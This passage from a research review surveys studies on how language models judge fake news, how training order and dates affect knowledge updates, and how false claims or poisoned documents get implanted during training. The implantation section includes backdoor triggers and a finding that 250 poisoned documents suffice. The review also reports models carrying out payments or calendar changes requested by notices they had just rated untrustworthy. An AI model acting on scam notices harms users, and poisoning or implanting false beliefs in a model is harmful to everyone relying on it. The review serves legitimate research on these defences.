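Claude and Gemini had far lower error rates here than in Zhang and Stadie's test, where newer models from the same two companies doubted more than half of the genuine passages. The wording of the question differed, but the age of the news is also a likely reason, since models trained years after 2020 may have read about these celebrities many times. Claude and Gemini may also have called nearly everything real. Lai measured how many fake articles were detected only for DeepSeek, which caught 51% of them. A "fake" verdict from DeepSeek on an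 entertainment story therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 3.

Lai tested whether the gossipy style caused the errors by having a model rewrite 50 of the real entertainment articles as sober news reports. DeepSeek labelled 10% of them fake both before and after the rewriting, while GPT-5.2's rate rose from 22% to 32%. In a sample of 85 cases of real articles labelled fake, the models' explanations often cited the difficulty of verifying private life or treated entertainment journalism as unreliable in itself. About a third did neither.

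Telling DeepSeek that it was a fact-checker with expertise in entertainment corrected 77 of its 155 false alarms, with no detectable drop in the number of fakes it caught. The same instruction corrected only 3 of GPT-5.2's 33 false alarms and introduced 7 new ones. When Lai repeated the original question with the same settings for 249 articles that DeepSeek had called fake, DeepSeek changed its answer on 94. Developers should therefore check false alarms separately for each topic and model, and should avoid discarding an article based on a single verdict.

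### Warnings, doubt and discernment

Warning a model about misinformation may make it better at telling true claims from false ones, or it may only make it more doubtful of all claims. Researchers have to measure the model's belief in both true and false claims to distinguish these effects.

Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, asked three models to rate, from 1 to 7, the credibility of 250 genuine public notices and 250 texts that other models had been told to make misleading. A short warning lowered GPT-OSS-20B's average rating from 5.80 to 5.38 for the generated texts, but also from 6.43 to 6.20 for the genuine ones. A general instruction to be sceptical lowered both averages more, to 4.45 for the generated texts and 5.82 for the genuine ones. Even an unrelated message lowered Gemma 2's ratings, and by more for the genuine texts (0.30 points) than for the generated ones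 (0.19).

Most of the messages in this test changed the models' overall level of doubt more than their ranking of the texts. But the sceptical instruction raised GPT-OSS-20B's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.82, and the short warning raised Gemma 2's from 0.76 to 0.82 without lowering its ratings of genuine texts.

These gains are doubtful evidence that the models became better at judging truth. Two annotators checked 150 of the generated texts and found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none demonstrably false. A model that became more suspicious of these texts was therefore mostly becoming more suspicious of true statements. Kanaan and colleagues also compared real fact-checked falsehoods with credible news, and the models rated the true items more than two points higher. But those claims had been circulating for some time, and the group suspects that the models partly recognised them.

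Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, used claims that were definitely false and too recent for the model to know. They had analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims to find the persuasive techniques used in misinformation, such as appeals to fear and hints of conspiracy. They used the results to write a briefing on how common each technique is and which ones tend to occur together, and added a reminder that persuasive language does not make a claim false.

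GPT-4o-mini then rated 240 invented claims and 40 true ones about events after its cutoff, while playing various survey respondents. Without a briefing, it rated the true claims 0.77 points higher on a seven-point scale. Asking it to consider accuracy did not change this gap. The briefing on techniques widened it to 1.61, and adding the reminder brought it to 2.06. With the full briefing, belief in true claims rose from 4.03 to 4.69 and belief in false ones fell from 3.25 to 2.63, so the briefing did not simply lower all the ratings.

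The reminder was essential for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On claims about which it reported having no factual basis, the techniques alone lowered its belief in true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 but did not lower its belief in false ones, so the gap between the two halved from 0.88 to 0.44. With the reminder, the gap grew to 1.96. In an experiment with 749 people, average belief in true claims was almost identical in every group. The full briefing's average benefit was small and not statistically significant, although people did get better at telling true from false on claims they found unfamiliar.

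For a filter, the ranking of claims matters more than the size of the gap, because a developer can set the threshold anywhere. GPT-4o-mini's AUROC rose from 0.68 to about 0.81 with the briefing on techniques, and the reminder added nothing. If the ratings of true and false claims followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that discarded 10% of the true claims would have caught about 27% of the false ones before the briefing and about half afterwards. This is a real improvement, but GPT-4o wrote every false claim, while people compiled the true ones from news outlets and official sources, so differences in style may have helped the model tell them apart. The briefing also helps less with bland false claims. A one-line report that Sanchez had taken office would contain no appeal to fear or hint of conspiracy for the model to notice.

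### Training a model to refuse or to accept

Kanaan and colleagues also trained models to resist false notices, and measured what the models did rather than what they believed. They had found that models often acted on notices despite expressing doubt about them. When a user asked a model to carry out what a false notice requested, such as making a payment or changing a calendar entry, the model still did so for between 27% (Gemini 3.6 Flash) and 99% (Qwen3-14B) of the notices it had just rated untrustworthy.

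Two smaller models were trained to refuse 249 false notices and to carry out the action requested in 249 genuine ones. They were then tested on 204 real scams and false claims and 203 genuine requests. The table shows how often the models acted.

| Model | False notices, before and after training | Genuine notices, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, rating credibility first | 77.5% → 27.3% | 97.5% → 96.6% |
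| Llama 3.1, no rating | 92.2% → 70.9% | 97.5% → 99.3% |
| Gemma 2, rating credibility first | 86.8% → 15.5% | 97.5% → 83.9% |
| Gemma 2, no rating | 93.6% → 43.8% | 97.5% → 99.0% |

The training helped much more when the model first had to rate the notice. For Llama without the rating, the benefit varied so much between training runs that it may have been due to chance. Gemma became more cautious but also refused more genuine requests. Comparison models trained only on genuine notices became more likely to act on false ones, doing so 97% to 99% of the time after rating them. Teaching a model to act on new information using only true examples might therefore weaken its resistance to false information.

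In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a model to accept what it is told so that they could test how models behave when they hold particular false beliefs. They put a claim, usually a false one, between special tags in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and trained it to continue with a document that assumed the claim was true. They repeated this for many claims.

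Afterwards they gave the model new false claims in the same tags. They counted a response as belief only if it relied on the claim and did not mention the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate of belief rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. The model had learned to accept claims in general, including ones it had never seen.

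Despite its low score, the original model often went along with a claim while attributing the information to the prompt. Training made the model more likely to use the claims and less likely to mention where they came from. It also changed the model's internal activations. A tool that translates activations into words produced words such as "false" and "incorrect" when the original model processed a false claim, but rarely did so for the trained model.

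The training worked less well for events dated after the model's cutoff, because the model continued to attribute these claims to the prompt. This attribution is useful for news, because a model that links a report to its source can discount the report if the source proves unreliable, which it could not do if it treated the report as its own knowledge. The experiment used explicit tags and mostly false claims, so it does not show that ordinary news training has the same effect.

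### Accepting a text once and learning it

Sutradhar and Roger also compared claims in the prompt with claims they had trained into the weights, using 10,000 documents for each trained claim. When a user insisted that the model was wrong, models kept the trained claims more often than the prompted ones, even when the prompted model had been trained to believe its prompt. Slocum and colleagues had similarly found that prompting alone did not produce deep belief. A model that repeats a false claim from an article in its prompt may therefore drop the claim as soon as someone challenges it.

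A model's judgment of a text also has no effect on how it is trained on that text, so identifying an article as fabricated protects the model only if the developer leaves the article out of the training data. How much the model would learn from the remaining articles depends on how often each claim appears, in what order, and alongside what other text. A test with a single prompt cannot measure any of these factors.

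## Training experiments on the order, dates and weight of new text

Training software normally shuffles documents, so a page from 2018 may follow one from 2024, and the model isn't told which is newer. Researchers have tried training on documents in date order, writing the date into each one, and changing the share of recent text. They mainly wanted to find out whether models become more up to date and how much older knowledge they lose.

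### Training in date order

Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, trained two models with 6 billion parameters on web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that collects a new sample of the web every month or so. They used 2.5 trillion tokens for each model. They trained one on crawls in date order from early 2018 to 2025, with about 315 billion tokens from each year, and the other on crawls from 2020 to 2024 in shuffled order.

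The researchers then wrote a test called KairosQA from Wikidata's timelines. It has 7,167 questions about well-known subjects whose answers changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025, most of them about sports teams, awards, offices and coaches. Each question names a year, as in "Who was the head coach of the Charlotte Hornets in 2024?", and the model ranks up to four answers. The wrong answers come mainly from neighbouring years, so knowing that someone once coached the Hornets is little help. Guessing would score about 25%.

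| Year in the question | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date-ordered model | 34.1% | 32.4% | 35.2% | 38.6% | 38.3% |

The shuffled model did best on questions about 2015 and 2020 and fell almost to chance for 2024, although its training text ran to that year. The date-ordered model was ahead by roughly 13 percentage points for 2024. Training the shuffled model for longer did not help, since its checkpoints all showed nearly the same pattern across years. Fabre and colleagues suggest that it did better on earlier years because pages about them turn up in one crawl after another. Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and other open models also got worse as the questions became more recent. On tests of general ability, the date-ordered model lagged for most of its training but caught up by the end.

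The gain came with a loss of older knowledge. The final date-ordered model scored about 14 points above chance on questions about 2024 but only 7 points above it on questions about 2020. The checkpoints saved after each year of text did best on the year just before their text ended, so the gap is not simply due to harder questions about 2020.

Fabre and colleagues tried two ways of recovering the older facts. One was averaging the weights of the yearly checkpoints, which lowered the score for every year. The simplest version lowered it from 34.1% to 29.7% for 2018 and from 38.6% to 24.6% for 2024. The other was replay, in which they filled half of the last 30,000 training steps with text from 2020. This slightly improved the ranking of answers about older years but made answers about 2021 to 2025 worse.

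The two models differed in which text they were trained on as well as its order, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of order. The shuffled model had no text from 2025, and pages collected that year contain a good deal of information about 2024. The date-ordered model also did much better on famous subjects than on obscure ones. When it had to write its own answers about 2024, it scored about 0.4 out of 1 for the most popular tenth of subjects and between 0.10 and 0.15 for the less popular half.

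Training on text in date order is a form of recency weighting, because later training steps partly overwrite earlier ones. It treats every fact the same way, so it should have the same weakness as the single half-life in the earlier example. A false birthplace that spread during the last month of a crawl would benefit from appearing late in training, just as the name of a new coach would. KairosQA results could not show this, because the benchmark covers only facts that change.

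### Writing the date into the text

Old and new statements need not conflict if the training text shows when each was true. In 2021, Dhingra and colleagues tried supplying this information by putting a short label, such as "year: 2014", in front of the text. They trained models with 737 million parameters to fill in missing names and dates in news articles from 2010 to 2018, and took each article's date from its web address or the page itself.

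They were trying to prevent what they called averaging. Articles from different years put the basketball player LeBron James on different teams, the Cavaliers and the Lakers, and a model that never sees the dates may end up with low confidence in both. The table gives results on TempLAMA, their test of changing facts, which scores each answer by how much its words overlap with those of the correct answer.

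| Training | Questions about 2010–2018 | Questions about 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no dates | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Nine models, one for each year | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| One model, with dates | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The gains are small. The model without dates, trained on text pooled from many years, did better on answers that had stayed true for a long time and worse on answers that lasted less than five years. The single-year models showed the opposite pattern. A model with dates can get some of the benefits of both pooling and separating the years. Dhingra and colleagues also updated such a model in one thirtieth of the steps needed for retraining, without losing what it had learned from older text. The advantage of adding dates shrank when the training articles covered 2004 to 2018, probably because the model then had more dated facts to memorise.

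*TiMoE* (2025) also uses separate small models, each trained on text from a different period. For a question about a given year, it switches off any model trained on later text. This reduced answers from the wrong period by about 15% but slightly lowered scores on standard benchmarks. The system sorted pages by when they were collected, so each period also contained older pages.

The same mistake could do real harm with date labels. If a crawl from August 2026 includes a page written in 2023 that names Peru's president at the time, labeling it 2026 would turn a true statement about 2023 into a false one about 2026. The label needs to give the date of writing, which many web pages do not state.

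Training after the update can also affect whether a model keeps both old and new answers. Developers often finish a model with preference training, in which it learns to favour one of two answers to the same question. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) tested a model on questions that asked for an old answer and specified its period. The model scored 0.782 after continual pretraining alone. A modified form of preference training, on data that included the old facts, raised this to 0.954. The standard form reduced the overall score for old and new facts to 0.738, below the score before preference training. Most of its pairs of answers differed only in style, so the training made the model less likely to give facts it had just learned.

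### Why date order gives a model little reason to use the year

Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, found that training on dated text in date order can stop the dates from being useful. They used artificial biographies so that both orders contained exactly the same text, which avoided the uneven comparison in the Kairos experiment.

The smallest models were trained on records of 25,000 invented people, with 1,000 records per person dated between 2000 and 2024. Every record gave six attributes. The birthday and birth city never changed. The university and field of study changed about three times over the period, and the employer and its city about ten times. One record includes the sentence "He worked at Under Armour in San Jose, CA."

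The researchers arranged these records into six training sets. They put each person's records in date order in three sets and shuffled all the records in the other three. In each group of three, one set had the year at the start of every record, one had it on a random half of the records, and one had no years. They trained models with 110, 350 and 682 million parameters on each set.

Models trained in date order became what Zhao and Zhu call specialists, which gave the latest answers correctly but did badly on earlier years, even when every training record included its year. Models trained on shuffled records that included years became generalists, which answered well about any year.

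The explanation lies in how much the year helps with prediction at any one stage of training. Let *I* stand for a person and an attribute, such as John's employer, *Y* for the year and *V* for the answer. Within a stretch of training text, the most that a model can gain from using the year is

R = H(V | I) − H(V | I, Y)

H is entropy, the average remaining uncertainty about the answer, in bits. The first term conditions only on the person whose employer the model has to predict, and the second also conditions on the year. The difference is the conditional mutual information between the answer and the year.

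Suppose John worked for Google for ten years and then for PepsiCo for ten. A shuffled stretch of text names both employers about equally often, so the uncertainty about his employer is 1 bit without the year and zero with it. Using the year therefore saves 1 bit. In an early stretch of date-ordered text, nearly all the records about John name Google. A model that ignores the year and always answers Google is right almost every time, so using the year saves very little and R is close to zero.

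In the artificial biographies, 99% of a person's attributes stayed the same from one record to the next in date order, compared with about 20% after shuffling. For the smallest models, R was at most 0.01 bits in date order and 0.69 bits in shuffled order. The total loss over the training set does not depend on the order, but each small training step uses only the text in that step. Copying activations between questions confirmed that the date-ordered model processed the year, but the year had little influence on its answer.

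Dates therefore help most when text from different years is mixed, because the model must then use them to choose between answers. Each real crawl contains pages of many ages, so R would probably be higher for a date-ordered crawl than for biographies sorted perfectly by year.

### The number of steps needed to replace an answer

Zhao and Zhu then measured how many training steps it took to overwrite an answer in each model. For each overwrite, they trained the model repeatedly on a single sentence that gave a new answer for one attribute of one person, such as "In 2020, John Ivy Bi worked at PepsiCo." They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and stopped when the new answer became more probable than any old one. The table gives the median number of steps for the date-ordered and the shuffled model, with the reduction in brackets.

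| Model size | No years in the text | Years on half the records | Years on all records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million | 51 / 88 (42%) | 53 / 75 (29%) | 53 / 73 (27%) |
| 350 million | 50 / 116 (57%) | 50.5 / 94 (46%) | 55 / 90 (39%) |
| 682 million | 49 / 118 (58%) | 50 / 100 (50%) | 54 / 87.5 (38%) |

Models trained on text in date order took 27% to 58% fewer steps to update than models trained on shuffled text, and the difference grew with model size. The savings were similar when the update added a fact about a new person instead. Including years in the text also made the models trained on shuffled text easier to update, though not as easy as the date-ordered ones.

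A formula predicts the number of steps fairly well from quantities that a developer can measure before the update begins:

N = D / (η·A·‖g₀‖₁)

D is the gap to be closed, log P(old answer) − log P(new answer). The learning rate η sets the size of a training step, and ‖g₀‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the initial gradient over all the weights being trained. The formula is based on how Adam, the training method the researchers used, adjusts the weights. On its first step, Adam moves every weight by about η in the direction that lowers the loss. Moving one weight by η changes the loss by about η times the size of its gradient, so the whole step closes about η·‖g₀‖₁ of the gap. Later steps tend to close somewhat more, and the constant A, which Zhao and Zhu fitted once at 1.27, corrects for this.

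In the earlier example, the model gives the old answer a probability of 0.90 and the new one 0.001, so the gap D is log(900), or 6.8. If the first step reduces D by 0.1, the average step reduces it by about 0.127, and the new answer overtakes the old one after about 54 steps. With a gradient half as large, it would take about 107 steps.

Across 18 models, the predicted and observed numbers of steps had a correlation of 0.91. According to the formula, the date-ordered model needed fewer steps in the largest models without years because its gradient was 2.40 times the shuffled model's, although its gap to close was 1.10 times as large. The formula predicted that it would need 46% as many steps as the shuffled model, and it needed 42%. The prediction was less accurate for the smallest models with years on every record, at 51% against an observed 73%. One reason is that shuffled models speed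 up more during an update than a single value of A allows for.

Neither the loss nor the formula has a term for whether the new answer is true. With 80 steps of training on one sentence, a typical overwrite would succeed in the largest date-ordered model without years and fail in its shuffled counterpart, whether the sentence was true or false. A model that learns the name of a new president twice as fast should learn a false name twice as fast too.

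Zhao and Zhu did not test resistance to false claims, and they treat needing fewer steps to overwrite a fact as an improvement. But every overwrite contradicted the training records about that person, and a third replaced a birthday or birth city, where a new answer can only be a correction or a false revision. The paper does not report results for these two attributes separately. For the smallest models without years, however, date order saved 51% of the steps on changing facts and 42% on all six attributes together, so it probably saved less on the stable facts. This may be because a date-ordered model has seen the same birth city in every record but the latest employer only in the last few dozen. If this held for web text, date order would help more with overwriting changing facts than stable ones, which is desirable, but it would not separate true from false updates to a changing fact,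 as with Fujimori and Sanchez.

### A shuffled past and an ordered present

Shuffling preserves a model's knowledge of the past, and date order makes its knowledge of the present easy to change, so Zhao and Zhu combined them. In their mixed layout, records from before 2021 keep their years and are shuffled. Records from 2021 onwards stay in date order for each person, and half of these records have their years removed. Zhao and Zhu also trained a comparison model on the same records, all shuffled.

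Only the mixed layout gave high accuracy on both dated questions about the past and undated questions about the present. Updating the mixed model took 16% to 44% fewer steps and did 5% to 57% less damage to facts about other people. In a test with invented software tools arranged by version number instead of year, the mixed model correctly answered 98% of undated questions about the latest version, compared with 26% for the shuffled model.

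They also tried a short course of such training on Gemma 2, an existing 9-billion-parameter model from Google. The text was 5,324 real facts from KairosQA, written as questions and answers, and ordinary web pages. Undated questions about recent years came in date order, and dated questions about the whole history in random order. Accuracy rose from 42% to 98% on current answers and from 40% to 99% on past years. A further update then took 1.3 times fewer steps than before the course, and 1.8 times fewer than after a shuffled course with the same text.

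Those accuracy figures are for facts that the course included. Replay in this experiment protected only the facts it covered. Accuracy was lower on KairosQA facts that the course left out, and Gemma now got wrong about a quarter of the questions about past years that it had previously answered correctly.

Even so, the result suggests why replay was disappointing in the Kairos experiment. Undated pages from 2020 name the officeholders of 2020 as current, so replaying them pushes a model back towards old answers. A dated question about 2020 does not conflict with a newer answer. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation, but a developer who replays old text has good reason to attach its dates.

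The layout sorts records by age, not by whether the fact can change. Birth cities appear in both the ordered and shuffled parts, and a false one in a recent record would fall in the part of the training meant to be easy to revise. To protect birthplaces specifically, a developer would have to separately judge which facts are stable.

### How much old text to keep

Web-scale training has no list of facts to replay, so a developer has to choose how much of the training text should be old. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) compared such choices in *TiC-LM*, using 114 web crawls from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on the first crawl, then updated them on each later one in order, with the same amount of text every time.

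The researchers trained some models only on the newest crawl. For others, they split each update evenly between the newest crawl and earlier ones, or gave every crawl so far an equal share. With equal shares, the newest crawl makes up less than 1% of the last update. They also varied the learning rate. In the basic schedule, it rose to the same peak and then fell during each update, while the alternative lowered the peak from one update to the next.

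The table shows the average loss per token for the 3-billion-parameter models, compared with a model trained on all the crawls at once. Lower figures are better.

| Training | Text from the newest crawl | Text from older crawls |
|---|---|---|
| Newest crawl only | −0.011 | 0.082 |
| Newest crawl only, falling peak learning rate | −0.002 | 0.058 |
| Half old text | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Half old text, falling peak learning rate | 0.016 | −0.002 |
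| Equal share for every crawl | 0.044 | 0.001 |
| Retraining from scratch about every two years | 0.037 | −0.003 |

Models trained without old text predicted new pages best but forgot the most. Making half of the training text old prevented most of the forgetting and made predictions of new pages modestly worse. When this mix was combined with a falling learning rate, the models predicted older pages as well as periodically retrained models did, and new pages better, with 2.6 times less computation.

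The best proportion depended on the subject. The next table gives the loss on questions or documentation from about the same date as the newest crawl, again relative to the model trained on everything.

| Subject | Newest crawl only | Half old text | Equal share for every crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, programming questions | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 |
| PyTorch, software first released in 2016 | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 |
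| Mathematics questions | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 |
| NumPy, software dating from 1995 | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

Replaying old text helped with mathematics and NumPy, where the older crawls hold much of the useful material. It hurt performance on general programming questions and PyTorch, partly because many of the replayed pages dated from before PyTorch existed. The best proportion of old text therefore depends on the subject, much as the best half-life depends on the fact.

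The models needed less replay of old text to retain general factual knowledge than one might expect. The researchers tested how well the models predicted names in Wikipedia passages that had stayed the same between versions. On older versions, the loss was 0.026 with no old text and 0.014 with equal shares of old and new text, but a falling learning rate without any old text lowered it to 0.010. Models often performed best on a given month's Wikipedia years after training on that month's crawl. New crawls evidently keep repeating facts that have not changed, which gives stable facts some protection from being forgotten, though mostly the ones that people still write about.

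Li and colleagues removed near-duplicate pages within each crawl but, by default, not between crawls. They reasoned that a later copy may be an edited page on which only a few important facts have changed. This is a sensible way to keep true updates, but it also keeps later copies of a false report, so the model trains on the report more times without any new evidence for it.

### Fresh crawls that contain old pages

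Some recent updates have caused less forgetting than researchers feared, possibly because the new data repeated old material. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, updated six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using educational web pages collected after each model's cutoff. Only about 30% to 40% of the web addresses in these crawls were new. The rest had been crawled before, though the pages may have changed since.

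They tested the models on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions from the news-based test Daily Oracle. Five of the six models improved on questions about events after their cutoff, and five improved on questions from before it. The average gains were 0.043 and 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores on thirteen tests of general ability barely changed. Öncel and colleagues attribute the improvement on older questions mainly to the revisited pages, which act as unplanned replay. This is plausible, but they did not check it by training a model on the new addresses alone.

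The averages conceal many individual losses. On true-or-false questions from before the cutoff, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 corrected 26.0% of its answers and spoiled 9.3%. Over all the training settings, the two rates rose together:

share of answers spoiled = 0.60 × share corrected + 0.025

By this formula, for every 10 additional answers an update corrected, about 6 more that had been right became wrong, and an update does more good than harm only if it corrects more than about 6% of the answers. On multiple-choice questions from before the cutoff, the net change was small, from a loss of 2.6 percentage points to a gain of 3.4, so most of the improvement on older events came from true-or-false questions.

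The models may not have been learning the news they were tested on. A further set of questions came from pages published after the last training text, so no training page could have reported the answers. Five of six models improved on these as well, by 0.028 on average. Better knowledge of recent background, or more skill at this kind of question, would explain that gain and may explain part of the gain on the main test. Daily Oracle scores are therefore an uncertain measure of how many true updates a model has learned.

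Öncel and colleagues found that the learning rate mattered, as it did in *TiC-LM*. The models learned little at very small rates, and at the largest rates the losses equaled or exceeded the gains. The quality of the text mattered more than the amount, since a selection of 6 billion tokens worked about as well as a broader one of 40 billion. This makes careful checking more practical for a developer, because there is much less text to check. However, the study selected text for educational value, and a clearly written page can score well on that even if it gives someone the wrong birthplace.

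### Choosing how recent the text should be

Another approach is to keep the training procedure unchanged and select newer documents. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, first showed that the age of text matters for prediction. They trained a separate small model on each year of three web collections and tested it on all the other years. The loss grew steadily with the gap between the training and test years, and it grew faster when the test text was newer than the training text.

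They then compared models trained on all pages up to a certain year with models trained only on the last five years. The models trained on the last five years usually predicted the following year's web pages and medical abstracts better, but neither group was clearly better on scientific papers from a preprint server. In a shorter round of continual pretraining, the most recent year of text was always best for medicine, but it was best for the preprints in only 12 of 18 cases. Recent data also helped when the researchers had a limited number of expert-labelled examples of software vulnerabilities. Training on labels from the latest year instead of all earlier years raised accuracy in the next year by an average of 2.63 percentage points.

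Thomas and colleagues suggest sampling old text less often as it ages, rather than discarding it, and using a recent test in the relevant subject to decide how much less. The most recent yearly test identified the better of the two selections in 97% of cases. For general web pages, a five-year-old test did so in 51% of cases, little better than chance.

A developer who gives more weight to the newest text may also be giving more weight to copies of the same claim, because language models can easily reword a claim many times. In the two collections that extended past ChatGPT's release in November 2022, an automatic detector estimated that the share of machine-written text rose sharply after the release.

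### Scores that would not reveal a false claim

These studies measure how up to date a model is, how much it forgets, or how well it predicts text, but none measures how many false claims it absorbed from the new text. The web crawls must have contained plenty of false claims, but nobody recorded which ones were false or asked the models about them afterwards. *TiC-LM* mentions disinformation only as something people might use language models to spread. Daily Oracle includes false statements in its true-or-false questions, but these are in the test, not the training text.

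Some of the scores could even improve as a model learned falsehoods. The loss on held-out pages measures how well a model predicts what people wrote. Suppose 500 pages in a crawl give a politician the wrong birthplace and the researchers hold out 10 of them for testing. A model that has learned the false birthplace from the other 490 will predict those 10 better than a model that has kept the true one. The researchers would record this as successful learning of new text.

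Tests built from Wikidata avoid that problem, because a model gets no credit for a false answer. They would still miss most of the falsehoods a model absorbs, since nobody chose the questions to match false claims in the crawl. The artificial biographies come closest to a usable test, because the researchers know every true answer and control every sentence. The researchers could add false birth cities to the latest records alongside real changes of employer, and count how many of each the model adopts under each training order.

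## Training experiments that put false claims in the new text

Four groups have trained models on false statements they chose themselves, so they knew what to look for afterwards. Churina and colleagues trained models on wrong answers to settled questions, and Slocum and colleagues used artificial documents that supported a false claim. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested whether false claims in training affect a model's later decisions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, changed one fact at a time and checked whether the change damaged the model's knowledge of other facts.

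| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What else the models read |
|---|---|---|
| Churina and colleagues | The share of statements about each fact that were false | Nothing |
| Slocum and colleagues | The plausibility of the claim and the number of documents | An equal number of ordinary web pages |
| Tian and Rizoiu | Whether the added statements were true or false, and how many there were | The same background text in both cases |
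| Zhang and colleagues | How well connected the changed fact was | Questions and answers about distant facts |

Most of the facts in these experiments were stable or nearly so, such as capital cities. No group ran the paired test proposed earlier, which pairs a true update with a false revision about the same office. The results are therefore better evidence of how falsehoods enter a model and affect it than of whether training can separate them from true updates.

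### The share of false statements

Churina and colleagues used 52 questions, such as the capital of France (Paris or Marseille) and the atomic number of gold (79 or 78). Each answer appeared in many passages, written in styles such as news reports, encyclopedia entries and forum posts. They trained four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, each on roughly 900 passages per fact, of which 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% gave the false answer.

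The models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time when the false share was 10%, 27% to 33% of the time when it was 50%, and more than 55% of the time when it was 90% or higher. The largest model had the highest rate, about 64%.

The main limit of the experiment is that the training text contained only these 52 facts. In an ordinary web crawl, very many pages name Paris as the capital of France, so the false share for that fact would be far below 10%. The share could be much higher for a less famous fact over a short period. In the earlier birthplace example, 1,000 documents a year gave the true answer, and 500 documents in a single week gave a false one. The false share would be 96% in an update on that week's text alone and 33% in an update on the whole year's text.

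Using a longer period, or adding replay, also dilutes true updates. In the companion example, a successor had taken office four months earlier. All the documents from those four months name the successor, but only 31% of the past year's documents do. With the longer period, the false birthplace and the true successor have almost the same share, so no rule based on shares could accept the successor and reject the birthplace.

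Ordinary text does not give complete protection either. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), false comparisons in the pretraining data still biased models after they were trained to be assistants. Poisoned documents can also plant a hidden trigger, a phrase that makes the model misbehave when it appears. For triggers, the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 were enough at every model size tested. But a made-up trigger has no true text competing with it, so this result may not carry over to contested facts.

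### Sudden flips

Churina and colleagues found that the share of false answers from the models tended to stay level for a long stretch of training and then rise quickly. When every statement was false, the rise became visible after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. They suggest that the false association builds up unnoticed until it passes a threshold.

Part of the abruptness may come from the way they measured it. For each question, they calculated

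margin = log p(correct answer) − log p(false answer)

and recorded only whether the margin was above or below zero. If it fell steadily from 6 to −6, the record would show no change at all until the midpoint and then a complete reversal. The regular checkpoints were also about 1,200 steps apart, although the researchers added extra ones early in training and around the first flips.

A right-or-wrong test can miss a large shift toward a false answer. After training on 500 false statements about each capital, Tian and Rizoiu's smallest model still scored the true capital higher in 15 of 33 cases, but the true capital's average lead in those cases had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 in log-probability per token. A developer could therefore track this lead for important stable facts during an update and stop before the answers flip. This would not work for changing facts, because a true update should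 shrink the lead too.

### Where the false answer appears

Churina and colleagues passed each layer's activations through the model's final output step to get a provisional answer from that layer and see where in the network the false answer replaced the correct one. The table shows the correct answer's raw score minus the false answer's in the last layer of the 3-billion-parameter model, averaged over the questions.

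| False share | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of the correct answer | 3 to 4 | −1.5 | −4.5 | −7.3 |

When the false share was 50% or more, most of the damage was in layers 25 to 36. For example, when asked for the fastest animal, the model favoured "cheetah" over "tiger" until about layer 28, then strongly favoured "tiger". The paper takes this to mean that the model still retrieves the right answer but fails to keep it. A simpler explanation is that a model's answers, right or wrong, only become clear in its later layers. This fits the result for a false share of 10%, where the preference for the correct answer was also strongest in the later layers.

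Copying activations from a clean version of the model into a single layer restored the correct answer in up to 56.8% of cases. This shows that the rest of the network could still produce the right answer. Copying activations is not a practical repair, because a developer who had the clean model could use that model instead.

Common, concrete facts reportedly moved more than specialised or time-specific ones, but this finding is weak. The supporting table identifies the questions at each extreme only by number. Two of those numbers match facts the paper discusses elsewhere, about the cheetah and the hockey puck. Both facts are common and concrete, yet they are at opposite extremes. "Time-specific" here can also describe a stable fact, such as the year the First World War ended.

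### Plausible claims are harder to detect afterwards

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims that differed in plausibility. Some contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Others were subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The remaining claims concerned events before or after the model's knowledge cutoff, such as a golfer turning down a move to a new league.

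The researchers tested whether the 70-billion-parameter model would use the false claims in other tasks or only repeat them. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The implanted claims generally influenced all three kinds of answer, though less reliably when they contradicted basic science. The model also kept asserting most of them through a four-turn debate with another model that argued against them. In a separate test on a reasoning model, thinking for longer before answering made almost no difference.

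The probability that the original model assigned to a false claim predicted how well the claim would take hold, explaining about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. The model's plausibility rating, when asked for one, was a weaker predictor. A developer could therefore estimate in advance which false claims an update is likely to implant. The same measure would also pick out true updates that are easy to learn, so it doesn't indicate whether to accept a claim.

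For claims about events after the cutoff, the researchers chose surprising true events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and wrote false versions in which the event did not happen. The unmodified model already favoured many of these false versions. High scores in this group should therefore be interpreted separately, because they partly reflect outdated information that further training reinforced.

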